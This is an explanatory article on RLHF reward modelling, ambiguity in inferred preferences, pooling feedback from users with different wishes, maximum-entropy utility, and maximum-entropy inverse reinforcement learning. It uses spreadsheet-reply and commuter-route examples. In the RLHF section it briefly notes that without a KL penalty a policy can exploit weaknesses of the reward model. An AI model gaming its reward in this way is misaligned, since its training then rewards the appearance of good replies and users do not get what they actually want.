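# Maximum-entropy inference of user preferences and the pooling of feedback from different users of AI assistants

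## What does an assistant try to infer about its users, and why is the answer ambiguous?

An AI assistant begins as a language model, a program that predicts how a text will continue. Such a program is not necessarily helpful, since the likely continuation of a question may be a wrong answer or another question. Developers therefore train the model further, and the standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF uses human judgments to estimate how good a reply is, then adjusts the assistant so that its replies score higher on that estimate.

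An assistant tries to infer what its users want from their feedback. A small amount of feedback fits many accounts of what one person wants, so the assistant needs a rule for choosing among them. One such rule is the maximum-entropy principle, which favours the account that assumes least beyond the data. Feedback also usually comes from many people who want different things, and whether the same mathematics can combine their wishes into a single standard for the assistant is a separate question.

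### Utility, feedback and reward

Suppose a user asks for a spreadsheet formula that turns text into dates, and the assistant could reply with the bare formula (A), the formula with two lines of explanation (B), or a long tutorial with the formula at the end (C). A user's *utility* for a reply is a number that measures how much they want it. Someone in a hurry might have utilities of 10 for A, 9 for B and 0 for C. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Doubling all three numbers and adding 3 gives 23, 21 and 3, which describe the same preferences. The ratio between differences doesn't change, so the step from C to B is nine times the step from B to A on both scales.

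This notion of utility goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who studied how people choose between lotteries over outcomes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that choices between lotteries determine utility only up to a shift and a positive rescaling.

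Nobody can observe a utility directly, so developers collect evidence of it. A *comparison* records which of two replies a person prefers. A *demonstration* is an example of the wanted behaviour, such as a reply that a person writes or corrects. From this evidence an algorithm learns a *reward model*, a function that scores replies and stands in for utility during training. The score depends on *features*, measurable properties of a reply such as its length. In practice most features have no name, because they are entries in a long list of numbers that the language model computes from the prompt and the reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives its length as 4,096 for the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA model and 12,288 for OpenAI's GPT-3. The simplest reward model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

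An assistant's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses what to do. For a language model, the policy assigns a probability to every possible reply to a given prompt, and training changes these probabilities.

### RLHF in three steps

InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, set the pattern for later systems. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, had them write demonstrations, and trained GPT-3 to imitate these. Writing an ideal reply takes far more effort than judging two existing ones, so the rest of the procedure relies on comparisons.

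The first step is to collect comparisons between replies. The contractors ranked four to nine replies to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of K replies contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36. The training set covered 33,000 prompts.

Next, the developers fit a reward model. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one reply to another equal the difference of their scores. If r(y) is the score of reply y to some prompt, then

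P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) classifies the formula as a random utility model. In such a model, every reply has a fixed underlying reward, each judgment adds random noise to it, and the person picks the reply with the higher total.

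Finally, an algorithm trains the assistant against the reward model. The assistant produces a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards replies with higher scores. No person judges anything at this stage. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts, is

expected reward − τ × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

Here KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy can drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. The contractors preferred the replies of the largest InstructGPT model, trained this way, to those of GPT-3 85% of the time.

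### Why the feedback fits many utilities

Researchers first encountered the ambiguity when learning from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is good according to that reward. But if every outcome is worth the same, all behaviour is optimal, so a reward of zero everywhere is always a possible solution, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Ng and Russell (2000) therefore began *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* by characterising the entire set of rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls all the rewards that fit the available feedback equally well the "feasible set", whether that feedback consists of demonstrations or comparisons.

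A clear preference for A over B rules out a constant utility, under which the person would be indifferent, but other ambiguities remain. The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a prompt changes no prediction. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives an example about replacing engines. Keeping a low-mileage engine has a true reward of 1.0, and replacing it has a true reward of −0.5. From the optimised policy, Rawat recovers rewards of 0.2391 and −1.2609. Both are 0.7609 too low, but the difference between them is still 1.5. This ambiguity is harmless in RLHF because a uniform shift doesn't change which replies to a prompt score higher, or by how much. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the level by convention, setting the average score of the demonstrations to zero.

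The loss of intensity is more serious. The user who ranks A over B over C could have utilities of 10, 9 and 0 for them, or of 10, 1 and 0. A policy that sends A half the time and C half the time has an average utility of 5 in both cases. A policy that always sends B has a utility of 9 in the first case and 1 in the second. Which policy is better therefore depends on the intensity of the user's preferences, which the ranking omits.

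Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, show that the problem also arises across prompts. In their example, one candidate assistant corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another makes small stylistic improvements on two. The second assistant wins two comparisons to one, although the medical correction matters far more. They prove that no algorithm restricted to such win-or-lose data can always find the most preferred assistant, however many comparisons it receives. The theorem concerns a single person's preferences, so the difficulty exists even without disagreement between users.

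Inconsistent answers can supply some of the missing information. If a user who faces the same choices many times picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 95% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies reward gaps of about 1 and 3. Skalse and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, noisy comparisons of this kind reveal more about a reward than perfectly consistent ones, though they note that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that real people's choices have that form. Nearly everyone will prefer a reply without a spelling mistake, and nearly everyone will prefer one without dangerous medical advice, so the frequencies are similar even though the medical advice matters far more. Preference datasets also usually contain only one comparison for any given pair of replies, which isn't enough to estimate how often a user would choose each one.

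One remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for the better reply. In a study with more than 25,000 such judgments from five labelers, a model trained on stated payments predicted them with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain comparisons. This is good evidence that the payments carry information the comparisons lack, but weaker evidence about how strongly people actually prefer a reply, because the test used the same kind of judgment as the training and no money changed hands.

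Even knowing which reply a user prefers doesn't tell us why. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and recommended checking recent sources. The user preferred the longer reply. This choice fits a utility for accuracy, for length, or for caution. On the next prompt, the shorter reply may be the correct one, and these utilities would then rank the replies differently.

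Ambiguity matters only where it changes what the assistant does. Skalse and colleagues treat ambiguity as harmless if all the compatible rewards lead to the same result in the intended use. A correct ranking is enough when an assistant has to pick the best of three replies to one prompt, but not when it must weigh gains on one prompt against losses on another, act under uncertainty, or serve people whose rankings differ.

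### How little one user reveals

Feedback from a single user is also sparse. A hundred replies form 4,950 pairs, so a user who answers 20 comparisons has covered 0.4% of them. Some answers follow from others, since a person who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, but a full ranking still takes many answers. A hundred replies have 100! possible orders, and no question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain, so no method of questioning can guarantee the full ranking in fewer than 525 answers.

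Features let a reward model apply what it learns from some replies to others. If a user repeatedly picks the shorter reply, the model can apply that preference to replies the user never saw. But with 4,096 features there are 4,096 weights to determine, and 20 comparisons constrain at most 20 independent combinations of them. The weights can still change in at least 4,076 independent directions without affecting the fit.

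Hired contractors are in a different position, since InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, with six or more comparisons each, amount to at least 198,000, or nearly 5,000 for each of the 40 contractors. Developers get their data in bulk by pooling many people's answers, which adds another assumption.

### One demonstrator or many

The Bradley–Terry model as described gives each reply a single score that does not depend on who judged it. Using the model therefore requires a *single-demonstrator assumption*, that all the feedback comes from one person or from people with the same utility. Liu and colleagues call such feedback homogeneous and observe that the standard model implicitly assumes it. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects that a homogeneous reward cannot always faithfully summarise preferences that vary between people.

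The assumption is partly justified because many requests have a shared standard of success. Nobody wants a formula that returns the wrong date, for example. Ouyang and colleagues tested the assumption by dividing their contractors into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the contractors they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%. The small drop suggests that one person's answers help predict another's. But all of these contractors had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions, so they are a poor sample of the public. They also did not write most of the prompts. OpenAI asked them to infer what the customer had meant, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors could misread the customer's intention.

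When two people give opposite answers, the cause may be *noise* or *heterogeneity*. Noise is variation in how people answer, as when someone misreads a reply or hesitates between two that are nearly equal. Heterogeneity is a real difference in what they want. Suppose 70 of 100 people choose reply A over reply B. All 100 may have the same utility, with A ahead by 0.85, and answer with the randomness that the Bradley–Terry model prescribes. Alternatively, 70 may firmly want A and 30 firmly want B. To tell these cases apart, we need more than one answer per person. If everyone answered the question twice, 58% would give the same answer both times under pure noise (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 100% under pure heterogeneity.

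The two call for different models. A common way to represent noise gives each annotator a reliability β, which multiplies the difference in scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(y) − r(y′)))

An annotator with a high β nearly always picks the reply with the higher score, and one with a β near zero picks almost at random. But as long as β is positive, every annotator is more likely to pick the same reply, so differences in reliability cannot describe people who want opposite things. Describing them requires scores that vary between people. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) does this by giving each type of person a separate set of weights on the same features. The formula uses only the product of β and the scores, so doubling someone's scores and halving their β leaves every prediction unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore cannot distinguish a person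 who cares a great deal from one who answers consistently.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) accepts that disagreement can reflect a real diversity of values, but adds that annotators sometimes respond without having any underlying preference. People can also share a mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeler who rewards confident answers even when they are wrong. If most labelers do this, their agreement will look like strong evidence of what they want.

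### Three replies and two groups of users

The three spreadsheet replies illustrate heterogeneity without noise. Of the assistant's users, 60% rank A over B over C because they want the formula and as little else as possible. The other 40% rank B over C over A because they want to understand the formula but prefer a short explanation to a long one. Every user answers every comparison according to their own ranking. The developer shows each pair of replies to a representative sample of users and records which reply they chose, but not who answered.

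| Comparison | Choice of the 60% | Choice of the 40% | Result over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A wins 60% |
| A against C | A | C | A wins 60% |
| B against C | B | B | B wins 100% |

If the developer pools the feedback, fitting one model to everybody's answers without recording who gave which, the reward model receives only these percentages. Rawat warns that a score fitted this way builds in a rule for weighing people against each other, even if nobody chose one. The rankings also don't show how strongly users prefer one answer to another. Users in the larger group may find B almost as good as A or hardly better than C, and those in the smaller group may find the bare formula slightly annoying or useless.

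## How does the maximum-entropy principle choose one utility from few answers?

Suppose the developer knows only that one user from the larger group ranks A over B over C. To estimate how much this user wants B, the developer has to choose one set of utilities from the many that fit the ranking. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the maximum-entropy principle for choosing probabilities, and the decision analyst Ali Abbas adapted it to utilities about fifty years later.

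### Entropy and Jaynes's principle

The *entropy* of a probability distribution measures how spread out it is. If outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

The logarithm here is natural, and outcomes with zero probability add nothing to the entropy. If one outcome is certain, the entropy is 0. If three outcomes are equally likely, it is log 3, about 1.10, and every other distribution over three outcomes has lower entropy.

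Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, proposed that a person with partial knowledge should adopt the highest-entropy distribution that satisfies the known constraints. He called it the "least biased estimate possible on the given information".

Suppose a developer knows that users ask zero, one or two follow-up questions after a reply, and that the average is 0.5. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give this average, as do 0.75, 0 and 0.25. But the first set implies that nobody asks two questions and the second that nobody asks exactly one, and the developer has no evidence for either claim. The entropies of these distributions are 0.69 and 0.56. Of all distributions with this average, the one with probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116 has the highest entropy, 0.90.

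### The exponential form and its link to likelihood

These probabilities come from a general formula. Let f(x) be the list of features of outcome x, and let F be the list of their known averages. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns a maximisation under constraints into an ordinary one by adding each constraint, multiplied by an unknown number, to the quantity being maximised:

−Σ p(x) log p(x) + λ(Σ p(x) − 1) + θ·(Σ p(x) f(x) − F)

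At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(x) is zero:

−log p(x) − 1 + λ + θ·f(x) = 0

Solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = exp(θ·f(x)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(x))

θ·f(x) is a weighted sum of features, like the score in the simplest reward model, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, finds the weights by setting the derivative of log Z(θ) with respect to each weight equal to the known average of its feature. Entropy is strictly concave, so there is only one maximum. In the example, the only feature is the number of questions and its weight is about −0.83, so each additional question multiplies the probability by e^−0.83, or about 0.43. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning applies the same formula to whole courses of action.

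The weights also have a more familiar statistical meaning. Suppose the average of 0.5 comes from a record of 80 conversations with 40 follow-up questions in total. A statistician who assumes the exponential form would choose θ by maximum likelihood, which means making the recorded data as probable as possible. The log-probability of the data, per conversation, is

θ·F − log Z(θ)

The derivative of the average log-likelihood is the recorded average minus the average under the model. It is zero when the two averages agree, which is Jaynes's condition. The maximum-entropy distribution is therefore also the maximum-likelihood estimate within the exponential family.

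This equivalence doesn't show that the exponential family is the right one. If 60 of the 80 conversations had no follow-up question and the other 20 had two, the average would still be 0.5. The fitted distribution would predict about 21 conversations with exactly one question, but the record would contain none. *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006), a critical notebook page on the subject, objects that nothing in logic or probability theory requires an analyst with the full record to keep only the average. If the analyst constrains every frequency instead, maximising entropy returns the recorded frequencies.

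If a maximum-entropy model's predictions persistently disagree with the data, Jaynes would conclude that the analyst left out a constraint, and he would treat the direction of the error as a clue to what it was. His example is classical physics, which failed to predict heat capacities around 1900 because it left out the constraint that energy comes in discrete levels. This is a good reason to check a maximum-entropy model against data, though the check helps little when there are only a handful of answers.

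### From probabilities to utilities

In *Maximum Entropy Utility*, Abbas (2006) applies the principle to preferences by giving a utility the mathematical form of a probability distribution. The analyst orders the outcomes from worst to best and assigns 0 to the worst and 1 to the best, which is allowed because the zero point and unit of a utility are arbitrary. The *increments*, the differences in utility between neighbouring outcomes, are then non-negative and sum to 1, like probabilities. The analyst picks the set of increments with the highest entropy among those that fit the known preferences.

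For the user in a hurry, utilities of 10, 9 and 0 rescale to 1, 0.9 and 0. The increments are 0.9 from C to B and 0.1 from B to A, with an entropy of 0.33. An analyst who knows only the ranking would choose two increments of 0.5, which have the maximum entropy, 0.69, giving B a utility of 0.5. In general, a ranking of K outcomes gives K−1 equal increments of 1/(K−1).

A utility of 0.5 for B means that the user is indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. But the user in a hurry would choose B over any gamble with less than a 90% chance of A. The method gives the wrong value for this user, and any method that has only a ranking will be wrong for some users.

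Abbas also derives the equal steps with a Bayesian argument. If every set of increments compatible with the ranking is equally likely, each increment follows a Beta(1, K−2) distribution, whose mean is 1/(K−1). With three replies, B's utility is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.29, so there is a lot of uncertainty around the single estimate. This uncertainty does not affect a single decision. Expected utility is linear in the unknown values, so an assistant that uses their means will make the same choice as one that averages over all the possibilities.

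Abbas also suggests the method for groups whose members can agree on a ranking but not on the numbers. The two groups of spreadsheet users disagree even on the ranking.

### Continuous outcomes and further answers

When outcomes lie on a continuous scale, such as sums of money, the slope of the utility curve replaces the increments. If nothing is known beyond the endpoints, entropy is highest when the slope is constant, so the utility is a straight line. A person with this utility is *risk-neutral*, meaning they are indifferent between $50 and a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Abbas compares the straight line with a standard family of curves that range from risk-seeking to risk-averse. Entropy peaks at the straight line and falls off equally on both sides, and he takes this to show that the method is not biased toward either attitude. But risk neutrality is a substantive assumption about a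 person, and it is often false.

Knowing some of the utilities improves the estimate. Abbas takes an example from Ronald Howard, in which a party host called Kim faces outcomes worth between $0 and $100 to her. On a scale from 0 to 1, she assigns utilities of 0.32 to $20, 0.57 to $40, 0.67 to $50 and 0.95 to $90. The maximum-entropy utility curve joins these points with straight lines and gives $70 a utility of 0.81, compared with about 0.83 on her actual curve.

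An analyst who also knows that Kim dislikes risk can use *minimum cross-entropy*. This method starts from a target utility with a suitable shape. Among the utilities that satisfy the constraints, it finds the one whose increments have the smallest KL divergence from the target's. The slope of the solution is the slope of the target times an exponential factor of the same form as before. With a logarithmic curve as the target, the estimate for $70 rises to 0.82. Maximum entropy is the special case in which the target is a straight line.

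Choices between gambles enter the calculation as inequalities. If the user prefers B for certain to a coin toss between A and C, B's utility must be at least 0.5. But the maximum-entropy answer remains 0.5, because equal increments already satisfy this constraint. A choice changes the result only if it contradicts the current utility.

*Some Notes on Maximum Entropy Utility* (2019) criticises the method because it can return an extreme case of what the constraints allow. Suppose there are three increments and the analyst learns that each is at least as large as the one below it. Maximum entropy still returns (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the extreme case in which all three are equal. The paper proposes "centralized utility increments", which minimise the total squared distance to the corners of the region that the constraints allow and therefore equal the average of those corners. Here the corners are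 (0, 0, 1), (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and their average is (2/18, 5/18, 11/18). For the user who prefers B to the coin toss, the corners are utilities of 0.5 and 1, so B gets 0.75.

The proposal makes better use of such answers, but its average can shift even when the user has revealed almost nothing new. With more than two increments, a constraint that cuts off a tiny part of the region can replace one corner with several, which pulls the average towards them.

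### A near-duplicate reply changes the answer

Suppose the developer adds a fourth reply, A′, which is identical to A except for a stray space at the end. The user finds it very slightly worse than A and ranks the replies A, A′, B, C. There are now three equal steps:

| Reply | Utility with three replies | Utility with A′ added |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| A′ | – | 2/3 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

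The user wants B as much as before, but its estimated utility has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3. This can reverse a decision. A gamble with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C has an expected utility of 0.4, so it is worse than B with three replies and better than B with four. With n near-duplicates of A in the list, B's utility falls to 1/(n+2). Near-duplicates of B ranked just above C would raise it. Whoever compiles the list of replies can move B's utility almost anywhere between 0 and 1 without asking the user anything about B.

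Centralised increments don't solve the problem, since they also give equal steps when the user provides only a ranking, but one more answer from the user can. If the user says that A and A′ differ by at most 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1, maximum entropy sets that step to 0.01 and divides the rest equally, which puts B at 0.495. Alternatively, the developer could use minimum cross-entropy with a target that makes the step from A′ to A very small. But when the ranking is the only constraint and the target satisfies it, the method returns the target unchanged, so the utilities would come entirely from the developer.

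Hadfi and Ito show in *Asymptotic Maximum Entropy Principle for Utility Elicitation under High Uncertainty* that when the list of outcomes grows without end, entropy is no longer a continuous function and the usual calculation with Lagrange multipliers fails. The equal steps would shrink to zero, since infinitely many equal numbers cannot sum to 1.

The near-duplicate example illustrates an old objection to maximum entropy, that its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* gives the example of an object of unknown colour. If the only category is "colourful", maximum entropy gives the object a probability of 1/2 of being colourful. If "colourful" is instead defined as red, blue or green, with each colour either present or absent, seven of the eight combinations include at least one colour, so the probability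 becomes 7/8. Similarly, someone who uses maximum entropy and knows only that half of all birds fly will give an unknown creature a probability of 1/2 of being a bird if the basic categories are "bird" and "flies", but 2/3 if they are "bird" and "flying bird".

Halpern and Koller reply that avoiding this dependence on the representation would be worse. They prove that a method whose conclusions never depend on the representation, and which also ignores irrelevant information, can conclude essentially nothing beyond what follows logically from the constraints. For the spreadsheet replies, the constraints imply only that B's utility lies between 0 and 1. They suggest requiring a method to give the same results under a limited class of changes, chosen to suit the problem. Their proof shows that some dependence on the representation is unavoidable, but someone must still decide whether to count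 A and A′ as one reply or two.

Continuous scales raise the same difficulty. Suppose a user wants replies to be as long as possible, between 100 and 10,000 words. A utility that is linear in the number of words gives a 1,000-word reply 0.09, while one that is linear in the logarithm of the length gives it 0.5. Jaynes addresses this difficulty for probabilities by measuring entropy relative to a reference distribution, which he derives from the symmetries of the problem. For instance, if someone knows nothing about the time scale of a process, changing the unit of time shouldn't alter their beliefs about its rate, and this leads to the logarithmic scale. A list of chatbot replies has no comparable symmetry.

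### Arguments for maximising entropy

Jaynes defends the principle by counting the sequences that produce each set of frequencies. In the 80 conversations with 40 follow-up questions, there are about 3 × 10^29 sequences in which 49 conversations have no question, 22 have one and 9 have two. These frequencies are close to the maximum-entropy probabilities. There are only about 3.5 × 10^18 sequences in which 60 conversations have no question and 20 have two, about 80 billion times fewer. As the number of conversations grows, the logarithm of the number of sequences with given frequencies, divided by the number of conversations, approaches the entropy of those frequencies. If all sequences were equally likely to begin with, nearly all of those with the right average would resemble the maximum-entropy distribution.

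*Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* accepts this mathematics but concludes only that maximum entropy is a shortcut for calculating probabilities in large samples under that starting assumption. The argument also doesn't apply directly to Abbas's method, because the steps in a person's utility aren't frequencies.

In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson derived the principle from consistency requirements. A rule of inference should give a single answer that does not depend on the choice of coordinates. It should also give the same result whether one treats information about two independent systems separately or together, and the same should hold for information about separate subsets of the outcomes. They concluded that the only rule meeting these requirements is to minimise the KL divergence from a starting distribution. Maximum entropy is the case in which the starting distribution is uniform.

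People usually doubt such axioms because consistency may have nothing to do with accuracy. According to the same notebook, the theorems in a related paper by Imre Csiszár describe which methods satisfy certain axioms, but don't guarantee that those methods produce accurate inferences. A defender can answer that consistency is all one can ask of a rule when the data fit many distributions. That seems fair, but the axioms take the starting distribution as given, so a developer cannot use them to decide how finely to divide the replies.

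Another argument for maximum entropy comes from a game described by Grünwald and Dawid (2004) in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*. A decision maker announces a distribution q, and nature picks the true distribution from those that satisfy the constraints. When outcome x occurs, the decision maker loses −log q(x), which is large if q gave x a low probability. The safest choice is the maximum-entropy distribution p*, which minimises the expected loss in the worst case.

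The proof is short when the constraints are averages. From the exponential form, the loss is

−log p*(x) = log Z(θ) − θ·f(x)

If the decision maker announces p*, the expected loss is the same for every distribution that satisfies the constraints, because they all have the same average of f(x). This loss equals the entropy of p*. If the decision maker announces anything else, the expected loss will be higher than that when p* is the true distribution. In the example of follow-up questions, announcing the maximum-entropy distribution gives an expected loss of 0.90 whichever of the allowed distributions is true. Announcing probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 gives an expected loss of 0.67 if the true probabilities are 0.75, 0 and 0.25, but 1.33 if they are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

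Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether people should use maximum entropy, and note that preparing for the worst case has problems of its own. Their result also depends on the loss, and they extend it to other losses by defining a different entropy for each one. For utilities, the logarithmic loss has no obvious meaning, since a step of someone's utility isn't drawn at random. Abbas mentions Castagnoli and LiCalzi's interpretation of utility as the probability of meeting an uncertain target, which would supply a random draw, but he declines to adopt it.

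If the loss is instead the squared error in the estimated utilities, the safest guess after a bare ranking is 0.5 for every reply between the best and the worst, however many there are. Near-duplicates would then not change B's estimated utility, but A′ and B would get the same estimate even though the user ranked one above the other. Safety is therefore a reason to choose equal steps only for someone who already accepts the logarithmic loss.

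### The conflict with Bayesian updating

Bayesian reasoners start with a prior distribution and revise it by Bayes' theorem as they learn more. Their current probability for an event must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after learning something new. Maximum entropy can violate this requirement.

Before learning the average number of follow-up questions, the developer would assign 1/3 to each of zero, one and two. Suppose they expect to learn the average and then maximise entropy again. The exponential formula would then give exactly one question a probability of 1/(e^−θ + 1 + e^θ). This equals 1/3 if the average is 1 and is lower for every other average. An average of 0.5, for example, gives 0.268. Unless the developer is certain that the average is 1, their current probability of 1/3 is therefore incompatible with the lower probability they expect, on average,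 to assign later. Grünwald and Dawid acknowledge that this incompatibility also arises with their generalised versions of entropy.

Jaynes avoids much of the conflict by using the two methods at different stages. He uses maximum entropy to turn initial information, such as a known average, into a prior, and then uses Bayes' theorem to update that prior with later data. In his example of an impurity atom in a crystal, he derives a prior for the atom's position from an average measured in earlier experiments, then updates it with data on how neutrons reflect from the crystal. This works if the initial information can be clearly separated from the later data, but it doesn't explain what to do when another average arrives afterwards.

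With utilities, the choice of method affects what an assistant learns from each answer. If a user prefers B to a coin toss between A and C, Abbas's method still estimates B's utility at 0.5. A Bayesian who began with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely would rule out those below 0.5 and get a mean of 0.75, the same figure as the centralised increments. But the Bayesian's uniform prior still spreads the increments evenly over the listed replies, so a near-duplicate of A lowers B's starting utility just as it did before.

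## How does maximum entropy infer a reward from demonstrated behaviour?

Abbas's method uses the preferences people report, but their actions are also evidence. A user who cuts the tutorial out of every reply and keeps the formula reveals a preference without ranking anything. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from such behaviour, faces the ambiguity described earlier. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied the maximum-entropy principle to this problem and tested the method on taxi drivers' routes. Driving is a convenient example because each trip is a series of decisions with easily measured features.

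### Behaviour as a sequence of choices

Researchers usually describe the behaviour as a *Markov decision process*. A person moves between *states*, chooses an *action* in each one and collects rewards. The next state depends only on the current state and action, sometimes with an element of chance. For a driver, the states are road segments and the actions are the turns available at the next junction. A *trajectory* is a complete sequence of states and actions, such as one trip from home to work.

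Arora and Doshi (2018) point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while a reward inferred from the trajectories still applies. If a street closes, a learner that has inferred how the driver trades time against tolls can work out which detour they would choose, but one that has only copied their usual turns can't.

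### Matching the demonstrator's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed that people can drive well even if they can't specify what driving well means. A driver weighs speed against safe distances, pedestrians and lane changes, and Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could write down the right weights. They assumed only that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, w·f, with unknown weights w.

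Suppose a commuter's trip has two legs. She can take the motorway or local roads on the first leg, and a toll bridge or a free tunnel on the second, which makes four routes. One feature is 1 if she takes the motorway and 0 otherwise, and a second is 1 if she takes the bridge and 0 otherwise. Over 100 trips she takes the motorway 80 times and the bridge 30 times, so the features average 0.8 and 0.3.

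Any model of her behaviour with the same averages earns the same expected reward as she does, whatever her true weights are. The proof takes one line. For any distribution over trajectories τ,

E[w·f(τ)] = w·E[f(τ)]

because the expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations. The right-hand side depends on the distribution only through its average features. If these equal the commuter's averages F, then both she and the model have an expected reward of w·F. With true weights of 3 for the motorway and −5 for the bridge, both earn 0.9 per trip. With weights of −1 and 4, both earn 0.4. The learner doesn't need to know which weights are right.

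If the model's averages match the commuter's to within a distance ε, and the vector w has a length of at most 1, their expected rewards differ by at most ε.

The guarantee is only that the model does as well as the demonstrator, so if the commuter chooses badly, a model that matches her averages does just as badly. The guarantee also requires the reward to be linear in the chosen features. Suppose the junction between the motorway and the bridge is always jammed, and using both on one trip lowers her reward by an extra 10 units. She then combines them on as few trips as her averages allow, which is 10 in 100. A model that combines them on 24 trips in 100 has the same averages, but its expected reward is lower by 1.4 units. Adding a feature for the combination would solve this, if the analyst thought of it. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loss in reward is at most proportional to the largest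 error in the linear approximation.

In practice, the learner has to estimate the averages from a limited number of demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng give a formula for how many are enough even in the worst case. If there are 22 features, each step counts 90% as much as the one before it, and the acceptable loss is a tenth of the largest possible reward, the formula gives about 30,000 trajectories for 95% confidence. Ziebart and his co-authors obtained useful predictions from fewer than 2,000 trips, but a single user of an assistant will rarely provide even that many demonstrations.

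Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the policies already found, and repeats until the margin is small. The best policy for given weights normally takes the same route every time, so it can't reproduce averages of 0.8 and 0.3. The algorithm therefore mixes policies by picking one at random at the start of each trip. Many mixtures have the right averages, but the algorithm has no rule for choosing among them.

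### Maximising entropy over routes

The table shows three distributions over the commuter's routes. All of them use the motorway on 80% of trips and the bridge on 30%.

| Route | Bridge only after motorway | Bridge rarely after motorway | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, bridge | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Motorway, tunnel | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Local roads, bridge | 0 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
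| Local roads, tunnel | 0.20 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Entropy | 1.03 | 0.80 | 1.11 |

The distributions in the first two columns link the choice of bridge to the choice of motorway, and the recorded averages give no evidence of such a link. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy, under which the two choices are independent. By the derivation in the previous section, it has the form

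P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ)

The weighted sum θ·f(τ) is the trajectory's reward. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. The commuter's weights are 1.39 for the motorway and −0.85 for the bridge.

Abbas maximises the entropy of the utilities, whereas Ziebart and colleagues maximise the entropy of behaviour. Their reward weights appear only as the Lagrange multipliers that enforce the constraints on the averages.

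The algorithm starts with a guess for the weights and repeatedly adjusts them along the gradient of the log-likelihood, which is again the observed averages minus the expected ones. With both weights at zero, every route has a probability of 0.25 and both expected averages are 0.5. The gradient is then 0.3 for the motorway and −0.2 for the bridge. Adding these values to the weights raises the expected use of the motorway to 0.57 and lowers that of the bridge to 0.45. Further steps bring them to the observed averages of 0.8 and 0.3, where the gradient is zero. As long as actions have predictable results, the log-likelihood has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck.

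A real city has too many routes to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination. For every road segment, it computes the total weight of all the ways to finish the trip from there. Comparing these totals at a junction gives the probability of each turn. The algorithm then makes a forward pass to find the expected number of visits to each segment, and uses these numbers to compute the expected features.

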